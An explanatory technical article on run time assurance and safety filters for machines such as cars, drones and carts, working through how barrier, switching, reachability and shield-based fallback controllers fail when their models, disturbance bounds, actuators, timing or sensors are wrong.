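# How certified fallback controllers fail when their model, disturbance bounds or sensors are wrong

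## What a certified fallback controller is and what its proof assumes

A certified fallback controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over from a more capable but unverified one when a machine nears danger. It comes with a mathematical proof that it can keep the machine safe. Engineers also call this arrangement run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) covers its use in road vehicles, two-legged robots, aircraft and spacecraft. The F-16 fighter carries one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell into a dive. The system predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet of altitude left.

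The unverified controller in that case was a person. The same arrangement appeals to engineers who want a neural network to control a machine that can hurt someone. But the proof is about a model of the machine, and real brakes, winds and sensors can differ from the model.

### The parts, on a braking car

For example, a car might have a neural network as its main controller and full automatic braking as its fallback controller. The network proposes an acceleration ten times a second. A monitor reads the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead, and computes whether the car could still stop in time. If it could, a switch sends the network's command to the wheels; otherwise, the switch sends the braking command.

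This layout is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes an unverified advanced controller alongside a baseline controller and a decision module that engineers verify beforehand. The decision module hands control to the baseline controller when the machine could leave its safe region within the next update period. The advanced controller can contain bugs without endangering the machine, because the proof depends only on the simpler baseline controller and decision module. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes.

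Designers keep the unverified controller because it usually performs better than the safe one. In their paper on SOTER, a programming framework for robots that uses the Simplex pattern, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) timed a drone on a course of four waypoints. The drone took 10 seconds on average under the unverified controller, which could hit obstacles, 24 seconds under the safe controller, and 14 seconds when the system switched between the two.

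### Constraint set, safe set and invariance

The constraint set contains every state that counts as acceptable. For the car, that is every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ 0, meaning the car has not yet collided. Being in this set does not guarantee that the car can avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which satisfies the constraint but will hit the wall whatever anyone does.

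Hence the need for a smaller set, the safe set: the states from which the fallback can, by the model, stay inside for ever. If full braking slows the car by a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), and the safe set consists of the states where

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

The function h is a barrier function, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. If the car's braking deceleration a is 8 metres per second squared (an invented figure, like the others for this car), the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

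Invariance makes the set safe. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every path that starts in the set stays there. It is control invariant if, from every state in it, some available sequence of actions keeps the path inside. Checking this directly would require examining every possible future. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a theorem of Nagumo avoids this. For a smooth h, it is enough to check that at every point on the boundary, where h = 0, some available action gives dh/dt ≥ 0. For the car, dh/dt = −v − vu/a, where u is the acceleration, and full braking (u = −a) makes this exactly zero, so the set passes. It is also the largest set that could pass, and it leaves no margin, because on its boundary only full braking works and the car stops with its bumper at the wall.

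### How four kinds of filter decide

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces or alters it when needed. The simplest kind switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter uses the model to predict the state one step ahead under the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, the fallback acts. At 20 metres per second and 35 metres from the obstacle, h is 10 metres, so the filter can even let the network accelerate. For complicated machines, h may be impossible to write down. The filter can then simulate the fallback from the predicted state and accept the action only if the simulated path respects the constraints and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still. Switching has a practical drawback called chatter, in which the brakes go on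 and off as the main controller pushes towards the edge of the safe set and the fallback pushes back.

A barrier filter acts earlier and more gently. It requires dh/dt ≥ −αh at all times, where α is a positive constant (in the general theory, an increasing function of h that is zero at zero replaces αh). Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks with h, so h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), which stays positive. Of the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposed action. If the dynamics are linear in the action, so is the condition, and with simple limits on the action the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. For the car, the condition is u ≤ −a + aαh/v. With α = 1 per second, again at 20 metres per second and 35 metres, the car must decelerate at 4 metres per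 second squared or more, which is half of full braking. The switching filter would have let the network accelerate there. With α = 2 per second, the car may hold its speed.

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from the dynamics. Let l(x) measure how far a state x is from failure. The value V(x) is the smallest l along the path that starts at x, given the best possible control. Where V is negative, no control can prevent failure. To allow for disturbances, the analyst turns the problem into a zero-sum game by adding a second player, who chooses the wind or the road slope, within a stated bound, to make that smallest l as small as possible. The states with V ≥ 0 then form the largest set of states from which the controller can avoid failure under every disturbance within the bound. If the worst slope cancels 1 metre per second squared of the car's braking, the stopping distance from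 20 metres per second grows from 25 to 28.6 metres. While the machine runs, the filter looks up V and, when it falls to zero, applies the action that raises V fastest. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the usual method computes V on a grid of states, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A shield needs a model with finitely many states, usually a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For the car, an engineer might divide distance and speed into bands and let the agent accelerate, hold speed or brake. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action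 now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. This is risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·p(s′), where p(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state s′. The shield permits an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold, which is 0.05 over 15 steps in their sample code. Suppose that holding speed leads with probability 0.1 to a band where the car crashes with probability 0.3 even if driven as safely as possible, and otherwise to a harmless band. Holding speed then has a risk of 0.03, so the shield permits it. If accelerating leads to the dangerous band half the time and otherwise to the harmless one, its risk is 0.15, so the shield blocks it. A pre-shield gives the agent the permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. When every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield permits the least risky ones.

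### The certificate as a conditional

All these filters rest on a certificate with the same logical form: if the state starts in the safe set, and if the assumptions hold throughout, then the state stays safe. (For a shield with a threshold above zero the conclusion is weaker, a limit on the modelled risk of each action.)

Desai and colleagues state the conditions for safety in a Simplex system whose monitor runs once every Δ seconds. Their theorem requires both controllers to run at least that often. The safe controller must keep the machine in the safe set forever from any starting point in that set. The machine must also stay safe for 2Δ seconds under any possible command if it starts in a smaller inner region, where the monitor may return control to the main controller. The monitor switches to the safe controller as soon as some possible command could take the machine out of the safe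 set within 2Δ seconds, which leaves time for the safe controller to run at least once. The theorem depends on the set of commands the main controller could issue, but not on that controller's code.

The proof for one component can assume a guarantee made by another. Phan and colleagues prove that a small ground rover never runs out of power. Its planning component turns back to the last power station when the battery falls below a threshold. That threshold is correct only if the navigation component guarantees that the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. They write these dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts, one for each component. If navigation broke its contract, the proof about the battery would no longer hold, even if the planner had not changed.

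When an assumption is false, the theorem no longer applies. The car may still stop without crashing. If the state does leave the safe set, how far it goes depends on the error in the assumption.

### The assumptions, and what would make each false

The proof first assumes that the equations of motion are correct. For the car, these equations include full braking from the instant the command arrives. They would be wrong if brake pressure took time to build, or if the car were heavily loaded and the braking figure came from an empty one. Wang and colleagues use a car on a race track as their running example, described by its position, heading, speed and turn rate. In their equations the car always moves in the direction it points, so sideways skids are left out. Learning the model from data does not remove the problem because, as Schoellig and colleagues note, a finite data set always leaves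 some approximation error.

Robust designs deal with such errors through a disturbance bound. Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and outside forces into one disturbance term and assume that it stays within a known, bounded set. The proof then holds even if the equations are somewhat wrong, as long as the bound is right. The assumption fails if a gust is stronger or a hill steeper than the designer allowed for, or if the model error is larger than any in the test data. In the drone study, Desai and colleagues set the wind bound at zero and assumed that obstacles stand still at known positions.

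Control authority is the largest corrective effect the actuators can produce. In the car, it is the 8 metres per second squared in the formula. Ice, worn tyres or overheated brakes lower it. At 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second is 40 metres, and a monitor that still uses 25 metres will brake too late. The design itself can also assume too much control authority. The barrier optimisation has a closed-form solution when the action has no limits, but an engineer who uses that solution on a real car in effect assumes unlimited braking. Wang and colleagues warn that including the limits complicates the design of a barrier function.

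Every filter evaluates its condition at the measured state, which may differ from the true one. If a car is doing 20 metres per second but its sensor reads 19, the computed stopping distance is about 2.4 metres too short. The proof assumes that measurements are correct, and noise, bias and stale signals all violate that assumption. Outright sensor failure can make the fallback itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty inertial navigation system could cause the F-16's system to roll the aircraft inverted and pull down into the ground. The system's requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed.

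A proof in continuous time assumes that the correction is immediate. Phan and colleagues state that they take execution time to be negligible. An overloaded processor or a late message breaks this assumption, and Desai and colleagues saw it fail in 104 hours of simulated flight. Their safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system had not run the safe controller soon enough for the drone to recover. The theorem was still correct, but its timing condition had not been met. The team believed that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but left testing this for future work.

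A shield's proof also assumes that its abstraction is correct. The model keeps only the features that its author considers relevant to safety, and in Pranger and Könighofer's tool the user writes the function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The abstraction is wrong if its transition probabilities are wrong or if it omits a feature that affects safety. For example, if the car's model has no variable for a wet road, the shield permits the same actions in rain as in sunshine. The translation function can also put the car in the wrong band. Pranger and Könighofer use algorithms that compute the risks soundly for the given model but do not correct any of these errors.

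### Proof and approval

"Certified" has two meanings that are easily confused. Control engineers call a controller certified when a proof of the kind above exists. Regulators call a system certified when they have found that it conforms to the criteria or standards for its class. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish certification from verification, which establishes whether a system meets its requirements, and from validation, which establishes whether it meets its users' needs. By these definitions, a safety proof is part of verification. Checking whether the model resembles the machine requires model validation, which further proof cannot replace.

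Regulators also express safety requirements as probabilities. Commercial aviation rules require safety to hold under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion. A conditional proof gives no such figure without evidence about how often its assumptions fail. The two senses of "certified" do overlap in places. ASTM, a standards body, publishes F3269, a standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first edition followed the Simplex pattern, and the second allowed other kinds of filter.

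## How errors in the model turn into safety violations

When an assumption behind the certificate is false, the filter still issues commands based on its model, and the outcome depends on how the real machine responds. In some systems, the state leaves the safe set only by a distance proportional to the error, which is called graceful degradation. In others, a small increase in the error turns a minor violation into an unbounded one. Both can happen to a braking car or a cart on a rail when the filter makes no allowance for the error.

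### A car with weaker brakes than its model

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road, which allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared rather than the 8 assumed in its monitor's model. It starts to brake 25 metres from the obstacle but needs 40 metres to stop. At the obstacle, the square of its speed is 20² − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so it hits at 12.2 metres per second.

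If the controller assumes a deceleration of a but the car achieves only b, the car hits the obstacle at v√(1 − b/a), where v is its original speed. For small errors, the shortfall in stopping distance is nearly proportional to the error, but the impact speed grows with its square root. If the brakes are 1 per cent weaker than assumed, the car needs only 25 centimetres more room than it has, but it hits the obstacle at 2 metres per second, a tenth of its original speed. A margin of 30 centimetres would have prevented that collision.

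The fallback cannot make up for the error, because it is already braking as hard as it can. Under full braking, dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a). This is zero in the model but −0.375v on the wet road, so h falls for as long as the car moves. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the same lack of spare control in reachability analysis, where even the best possible control only just avoids failure from the boundary of the computed set. The largest safe set that a model allows is therefore the most exposed to errors in that model.

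A barrier filter does somewhat better on the same road. With α = 1 per second and a network that commands a steady 20 metres per second, the filter starts to brake gently 45 metres from the obstacle. About 1.2 seconds later it commands harder braking than the wet road allows, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second. The filter has no more information about the wet road than the switching monitor had, and does better only because it starts braking earlier.

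### A steady push against a barrier filter

The cart allows a cleaner calculation. Let x be its distance in metres from a painted line that it must not cross, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0 and the barrier function is h = x. The motor sets the velocity u, and something the model leaves out, perhaps a slight slope, adds a velocity d:

dx/dt = u + d.

The filter's model has d = 0, so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes u ≥ −αx. Suppose that the main controller always asks for u = −1, straight at the line. Far from the line, the filter lets this through. Within 1/α metres of it, the filter replaces the command with −αx, and the real motion is

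dx/dt = −αx + d.

Without a push, the cart creeps up to the line and never crosses it. With a push of d = −0.5, it comes to rest where −αx = 0.5, at x = −0.5/α. That is half a metre over the line for α = 1 and 10 centimetres over for α = 5. Doubling the push doubles the violation. For either α, the motor ends up supplying the 0.5 metres per second needed to hold the cart still, and α only determines how far over the line the cart must be before the filter commands that speed.

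The violation stays limited because the barrier condition still applies outside the safe set. When h is negative, −αh is positive, so the filter requires the cart to move back towards the line, and to move faster the further out it is. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) generalised this in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They define a function that is zero in the safe set and equals −h outside it, and show that it decreases along every path of the unperturbed system that starts outside, so the safe set attracts nearby states. Under a small persistent disturbance, a slightly larger set therefore attracts them instead. If the disturbance shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, the original set stays invariant.

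A fallback can pass the same proof without this property. Suppose the fallback stops the motor at the line and keeps it stopped. In the model, dh/dt = 0 on the boundary, which satisfies Nagumo's condition, so the safe set is invariant. But a push of just one centimetre per second now carries the cart past the line and ever further away. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) notes more generally that a safe system can lose its safety under arbitrarily small perturbations. It calls a system "robustly safe" only if the system stays safe under some strictly positive amount of perturbation, which may vary from state to state.

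An older form of barrier function goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Xu and colleagues advise against using it when the model may be wrong. If a disturbance makes a crossing unavoidable, the command from a filter built on this form grows without limit as the state nears the edge, and the filter has no condition to apply once the state is outside the set. A function that passes through zero at the edge lets the state cross and return with finite commands.

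Whether an actuator error causes a violation also depends on the command needed at the edge of the safe set. If the motor delivered only 60 per cent of the commanded velocity and nothing pushed the cart, the cart would still never cross the line, because the filter commands zero velocity there. The same kind of error makes the car crash, because the model requires full braking at the edge of the car's safe set.

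### Input-to-state safety

The calculation for the cart carries over to any barrier filter if the error can lower dh/dt by at most a fixed amount δ. The filter then guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ.

Let η = h + δ/α. Since δ/α is constant, dη/dt ≥ −αη, which is the original barrier condition with η in place of h. If η starts at or above zero, it stays there by the original argument, so h never falls below −δ/α.

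Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give this property a general definition. The controller intends to apply a command k(x), but the machine receives k(x) + d(t). The safe set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some maximum size, the larger set

{x : h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0}

is forward invariant. Here ‖d‖ is the largest size that the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With no disturbance, the larger set is the safe set itself. When the barrier condition has the linear form −αh, the enlargement shrinks in proportion to 1/α, as it did for the cart.

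Kolathaya and Ames wanted such a definition for practical reasons. In earlier work on teams of quadrotors, actuation and sensing delays had led to collisions, and in lane-keeping tests, small sensing errors had taken vehicles over the limits of narrow lanes. Engineers usually added a buffer to prevent such failures, but they had no theory for how large it should be.

Xu and colleagues tested the bound in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h was the gap minus 1.8 times the following car's speed. The controller assumed a flat road, while the simulated road rose and fell with a slope of up to 10 per cent. With α = 5, the theory allows a violation of up to 1.8 × 9.81 × 0.1/5 = 0.353 metres. In the simulation h stayed above −0.3525 metres, so the bound was almost exact. At 20 metres per second, where the required gap is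 36 metres, a violation of this size puts the car about 1 per cent too close, which is harmless in practice.

Further simulations varied α from 1 to 10 and the slope from 10 to 40 per cent. Violations shrank as α grew, while the braking force increased. The simulations put no limit on that force.

In many machines the command doesn't affect dh/dt directly. For example, a motor's force changes a robot's acceleration, so the force appears only in the second derivative of the robot's position. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends both results by Xu and colleagues to such cases.

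All of this depends on δ being a fixed number, and it need not be one. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u,

in which x must stay at or below 2, so h = 2 − x. With u = 0 the state decays towards zero, so a fallback that does nothing is safe. Now let a constant error d enter with the command, so that dx/dt = x(dx − 1). If the state starts at the boundary, x = 2, it returns to zero for any d below 0.5, without the slightest violation. For any d above 0.5, it grows without limit. With d = 1, the case that Kolathaya and Ames describe, it reaches infinity after ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time.

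A minimum-change filter would not help here if the main controller also outputs u = 0. That command satisfies the barrier condition with α = 1 at every x, so the filter never changes it. The error lowers dh/dt by x²d, which keeps growing as the state moves away, while the correction stays at zero. Kolathaya and Ames repair the example by adding −x² to the command, a form of tightened condition, so that the correction grows with the factor that multiplies the error. For d = 1, this guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25.

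### Too little control authority

The cart's filter could command any velocity. If the motor is instead limited to 1 metre per second in either direction, the cart settles as follows.

| Push d (m/s) | Final position for α = 1 (m) | Final position for α = 5 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| −1.2 | none: drifts out at 0.2 m/s | none: drifts out at 0.2 m/s |

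Up to a push of 1 metre per second, the violation is proportional to the error. Beyond that, the motor cannot hold the cart even at full effort, and after a minute with d = −1.2 the cart is more than 12 metres over the line. A larger α does not reduce this drift, and it makes it harder to notice that the motor is nearing its limit. With α = 5 and a push of 0.9, the cart sits only 18 centimetres over the line, although the motor is already at 90 per cent of its limit. An engineer who watched only the position would see a small, steady violation and have little reason to expect the cart to run away.

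It is better to watch the motor's effort, and *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) defines a quantity for doing so. For a machine with one actuator, the safety conditions and the actuator limits together leave a range of acceptable commands. Fikri computes a signed reserve from the two ends of that range. The reserve is negative when no available command meets every condition, which is called infeasibility. He simulated a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 newton-metres under 16 extreme combinations of model error. The robot stayed safe in all of them, but the smallest reserve was 0.0073 newton-metres, about 0.6 per cent of the limit, so a slightly larger error could have left no acceptable torque. Fikri's guarantee also excludes errors in how strongly the actuator acts on the machine, such as weak brakes, unless they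 fit the form of disturbance that the proof covers.

Graceful degradation relies on the controller pulling the state back to the safe set, which also uses up control authority. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) requires the barrier condition to hold with a margin at every state, both inside and outside the safe set. The car's barrier function does not meet this requirement even when the model is perfect. Full braking gives dh/dt = 0, the maximum possible, so a car slightly outside its safe set cannot get back in while it is moving. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves the needed control authority in advance. It computes a set that the controller could keep the state inside despite an artificial disturbance, then certifies only a shrunken copy of that set. The control authority reserved for the artificial disturbance can then bring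 the state back. This makes the safe set smaller and the filter intervene more.

How much a temporary overload matters depends on the machine's dynamics. If a gust pushes the cart at 1.2 metres per second for ten seconds and then stops, the filter brings the cart back to the line. But suppose the rail peaks at the line and falls away ever more steeply on both sides, so that dx/dt = x + u + d. Once the cart is more than a metre over the line, the slope is stronger than the motor, so the cart keeps going even after the gust ends. Machines that tip over, such as balancing robots, have a similar point of no return, and a brief error can take them past it.

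### Actuators that respond late

An unmodelled delay can cause a violation with no outside disturbance at all. Real motors take time to reach the commanded speed. Suppose that the cart's actual motor speed w follows the command u with a lag of τ = 0.2 seconds:

τ dw/dt = u − w, with dx/dt = w.

The filter's model still assumes that w = u. There is no push, and the main controller again asks for u = −1.

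With α = 5, the filter starts to slow the cart 20 centimetres from the line. The motor cannot respond quickly enough, and the cart crosses the line after 0.24 seconds at 0.55 metres per second. It goes about 6 centimetres past the line (x ≈ −0.06) before it turns back. With α = 1, the filter starts slowing the cart one metre from the line, and the cart never crosses.

The difference arises because, while the filter is active, the two equations combine into τx″ + x′ + αx = 0, the equation of a damped spring. The cart overshoots the line if 4ατ is greater than 1, so with a lag of 0.2 seconds it stays behind the line only if α is 1.25 per second or less.

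This is consistent with input-to-state safety. The lag acts like an input error w − u, which equals −τ dw/dt, so the error grows with how fast the motor's speed has to change. Raising α demands quicker changes and so enlarges the error that a high α is supposed to suppress. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, stress that such an error depends on the commands and so is not simply an outside disturbance. An engineer therefore cannot determine its size from environmental data such as weather records or road maps. Their method bounds the error's accumulated effect over time, relative to the commands, and tightens the barrier condition accordingly.

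To show what happens without that correction, they simulated a point mass travelling past a circular obstacle of radius 1.5, with α = 5. With the correct model, the mass went round the obstacle. When they added an unmodelled delay of 0.13 seconds, the mass cut slightly into the obstacle, and the commands oscillated for as long as the filter was active. Longer delays produced larger violations. They report similar problems with an unmodelled first-order lag, like the one in the cart example.

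A high α is sometimes safer than a low one. If the cart has both the lag and the steady push of 0.5, then with α = 5 it swings out to 19 centimetres over the line and settles at 10. With α = 1 it doesn't swing, but it settles at 50. The more serious danger of a high α comes from pure delay, where nothing happens for a fixed time after each command. If the delay is longer than π/(2α), the cart's swings across the line never die out. That limit is 1.57 seconds for α = 1 but only 0.31 seconds for α = 5.

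Control engineers call that figure a delay margin, and they normally check the main controller's margins before they approve it. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, warn that these margins may not hold once the filter is added. While the barrier condition is active, the filter adds its own term to the command, so the aircraft no longer follows the dynamics its designers tuned. The paper's formula implies that if a machine has only one actuator, an active condition fixes the command completely and the main controller's feedback cancels out. The researchers propose filtering the target that the flight controller receives instead of the command it sends.

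*Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) identifies the same gap in the theory. Existing certificates mostly establish how robust safety is and give little information about how much the filter reduces the robustness of stability when it intervenes. The paper derives gain, phase and delay margins for the filtered system, but only for linear systems with a linear safety constraint.

### A disturbance bound that is right in only one place

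The errors so far have applied everywhere, but a model is often good in one region and poor in another. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a reachability filter's guarantee can still hold in this case. The result concerns the filter's value function V(x), which measures how far from failure the controller can guarantee to stay.

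Fisac and colleagues prove that, for any level c ≥ 0, if the real disturbance is within the assumed bound at every state where V(x) = c, then the set where V(x) ≥ c is invariant under the computed safe policy. This is true even if the bound is wrong at every other state. Designers had usually assumed that the bound holds everywhere, or at least throughout the constraint set.

The proof starts from the fact that at any state where V is c or more, some action keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound. Every set of the form V(x) ≥ c is therefore invariant in the model, not just the full safe set, for which c = 0. Because paths are continuous, the state can leave such a set only by crossing its boundary, and only the disturbance on the boundary can push it across. Errors in the interior may move the state but cannot take it out of the set, and errors beyond the boundary do not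 matter because the state never gets there.

For example, suppose the cart's motor can manage 1 metre per second and the assumed bound on the push is 0.5. The motor is stronger than any push within the bound, so the cart can always retreat from the line, and V(x) = x. Now suppose the rail is steeper than expected near the line, so that the real push is 0.4 at half a metre or further away but rises to 1.2 over the last 30 centimetres. A filter that applies the safe policy only when V = 0 lets the cart cross the line, because the push there is stronger than the motor. If the filter applies the policy at V = 0.5 instead, the cart retreats at 0.6 metres per second and never enters the steep stretch.

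The filter needs no change in the reverse case, where the steep stretch lies between half a metre and a metre from the line and the push at the line is only 0.4. The cart rolls through the steep stretch faster than the model predicts, but the bound is correct at the line, so the original filter stops the cart there.

This helps because an engineer rarely has equally good data about every state. A drone's model may be accurate in open air and poor within a few centimetres of the ground, where its own downwash disturbs it. The result lets the designer give up the region near the ground and keep a valid guarantee for the rest. If the filter already stores V, the designer can do this by changing one threshold, without recomputing the value function.

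Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a designer cannot learn from the result which level to choose, or whether a valid one exists. They address this with a monitor that tracks confidence in the model during operation. They also treat the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. For the result to cover a gust that varies over time, the gust would have to be within the bound whenever the state is on the chosen level, and past measurements there cannot guarantee that.

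The reachability filter's policy also gives some protection. At the line, the barrier filter commands zero speed, which is all its model requires, while the reachability filter commands full speed away from the line because that raises V fastest. Fisac and colleagues prefer this stronger response when the model is uncertain, although a smaller correction would satisfy the theory. Under a steady push of 0.5, the reachability filter keeps the cart from crossing the line, whereas the barrier filter with α = 1 lets it go half a metre over. A motor lag of 0.2 seconds still carries the cart about 6 centimetres past the point where the policy takes over, but switching at V = 0.1 would leave enough room for that.

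### What separates proportional from sudden failure

The level-set argument also works outside the safe set. For any level of h, positive or negative, an engineer can check whether the filter's actual command, combined with the actual error, keeps h from falling at that level. This is Nagumo's condition applied to the real dynamics instead of the model. If a level at or above zero passes and the state starts within it, there is no violation. If only a negative level passes, the violation goes no further than that level. If no level passes, nothing in the filter limits the violation.

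Failure is proportional when the level that passes moves outwards smoothly as the error grows, and sudden when that level disappears. For the cart, the level is at −|d|/α until the push reaches 1 metre per second, and then it disappears. In the example from Kolathaya and Ames, the boundary passes until the error reaches 0.5, after which no level outside it passes. The car with the switching filter has no reserve, so any weakness in the brakes removes every level the car could hold while moving.

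Such a level depends on four conditions. The filter's correction must grow as the state moves out, unlike that of the fallback that only stops the motor. The actuators must still be stronger than the error at that level, and the effect of the error must not grow faster than the correction. The actuators must also respond quickly compared with 1/α. This last condition needs a separate check because h does not include the speed of a motor that responds late, and a cart can coast through a level that it could have held from rest.

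Even a proportional failure can be serious, depending on the distance between the edge of the safe set and the edge of the constraint set. The cruise-control car came 35 centimetres too close but was still some 35 metres from the car in front. If the cart's painted line were a wall, crossing it by even a centimetre would cause a collision.

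## Errors in sensing, state estimation and timing

A filter checks its condition at the estimated state, so it can act wrongly even when its model is perfect and its actuators are strong. Take the cart again, with no push and no motor lag, and suppose that its position sensor reads 30 centimetres too high. The estimate is x̂ = x + 0.3. The main controller still drives at the line, and near the line the filter commands a velocity of −αx̂. The real motion is therefore

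dx/dt = −α(x + 0.3),

and the cart comes to rest 30 centimetres over the line.

At that point the filter computes h = 0 and commands zero velocity, which satisfies its condition exactly. The true h is −0.3, so the condition evaluated at the true position would require the cart to move back at 0.3α metres per second. Raising α reduced the violation caused by a steady push, but here it only makes the cart reach the same wrong position sooner.

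### Correcting for an error of known size

If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds ε, the cart's filter can allow for it by subtracting ε from x̂. In most machines, the error also distorts the predicted effect of each command. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) derives a correction for both effects.

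If the dynamics are linear in the command u, then dh/dt = r(x) + g(x)u, where r is the rate of change with no command and g is the effect of each unit of command. The barrier condition at the true state is r(x) + g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0, but the filter can evaluate the left side only at x̂. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function changes. If r has the constant L₁, then moving the state by a distance ε changes r by at most L₁ε. With L₂ for g and L₃ for αh, the left side can be smaller at the true state than at the estimate by at most ε(L₁ + L₂|u| + L₃). It is therefore enough to require

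r(x̂) + g(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂|u| + L₃).

Dean and colleagues call h a measurement-robust barrier function if, for every estimate that can arise in the safe set, some command satisfies this condition by a small margin. The |u| term turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which a computer can still solve efficiently during operation.

For example, suppose that the braking car is 35 metres from the obstacle, with a perfect distance sensor and an estimated speed of 20 metres per second. With α = 1 per second, the uncorrected filter demands a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. If the car is really doing 21 metres per second, the true condition demands 5.2, so the command violates it. For speeds up to 24 metres per second, the constants are L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1/8 and L₃ = 3, which give these results:

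| Speed error allowed for, ε (m/s) | Deceleration the corrected condition demands (m/s²) | Deceleration that suffices at every possible speed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 2.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second squared. With ε = 2.5, no available command meets the corrected condition, although moderate braking would have been safe at every speed the car might be doing. The correction is too strict because it adds up the worst changes in r, g and αh, which do not all occur at the same speed, and because it uses the steepest slope of αh anywhere in the range.

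Stronger brakes would not always restore a usable command. Each extra unit of |u| adds |g(x̂)| to the left side of the condition and εL₂ to the right. Once εL₂ reaches |g(x̂)|, no command does better than u = 0, so a usable command exists only if u = 0 satisfies the condition. For the car, this happens at ε = 20 metres per second, when it might be standing still and braking might have no effect on h. In other machines, g can change sign within the range of error, so the same command might raise h or lower it. Dean and colleagues often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition in exchange for a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns a command, but not necessarily a safe one.

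They tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its position and pitch from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. With the bound on estimation error set to ε = 0.2, the corrected filter kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary barrier filter let it leave from the same starting point. The largest estimation error in the corrected run was 0.201, slightly above the bound. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. The run therefore supports the method but does not quite meet the conditions of its theorem. The theorem also needs a bound on the error at every state, which is a harder problem for learned perception because machine-learning analyses usually concern the average error.

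### Correcting without knowing the size

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada leave ε out of the condition altogether in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. In the simplest version, their filter requires

r(x̂) + g(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁|g(x̂)| + γ₂g(x̂)²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants that the engineer chooses. If the actuators have no limits, some command satisfies this wherever an ordinary barrier function exists, because the right side vanishes at states where the command has no effect.

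The proof treats an error in the state estimate as an error in the command, because the filter applies the command for x̂ instead of the one for x. If the control law is continuous, a small estimation error causes only a small command error. Let σ be the largest such command error, which lowers dh/dt by at most |g|σ. If σ is no larger than γ₁, the first term on the right cancels this effect, so the original safe set stays invariant and attracts nearby states. If σ is larger, the second term limits the violation, and h eventually stays above −(σ − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). If h starts above this bound, it never falls below it.

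For the cart, g = 1. With α = 1 per second and γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1, the result guarantees no violation for sensor errors up to 10 centimetres. For the 30-centimetre error, it allows a violation of up to 10 centimetres, and the cart comes to rest with a violation of exactly that size.

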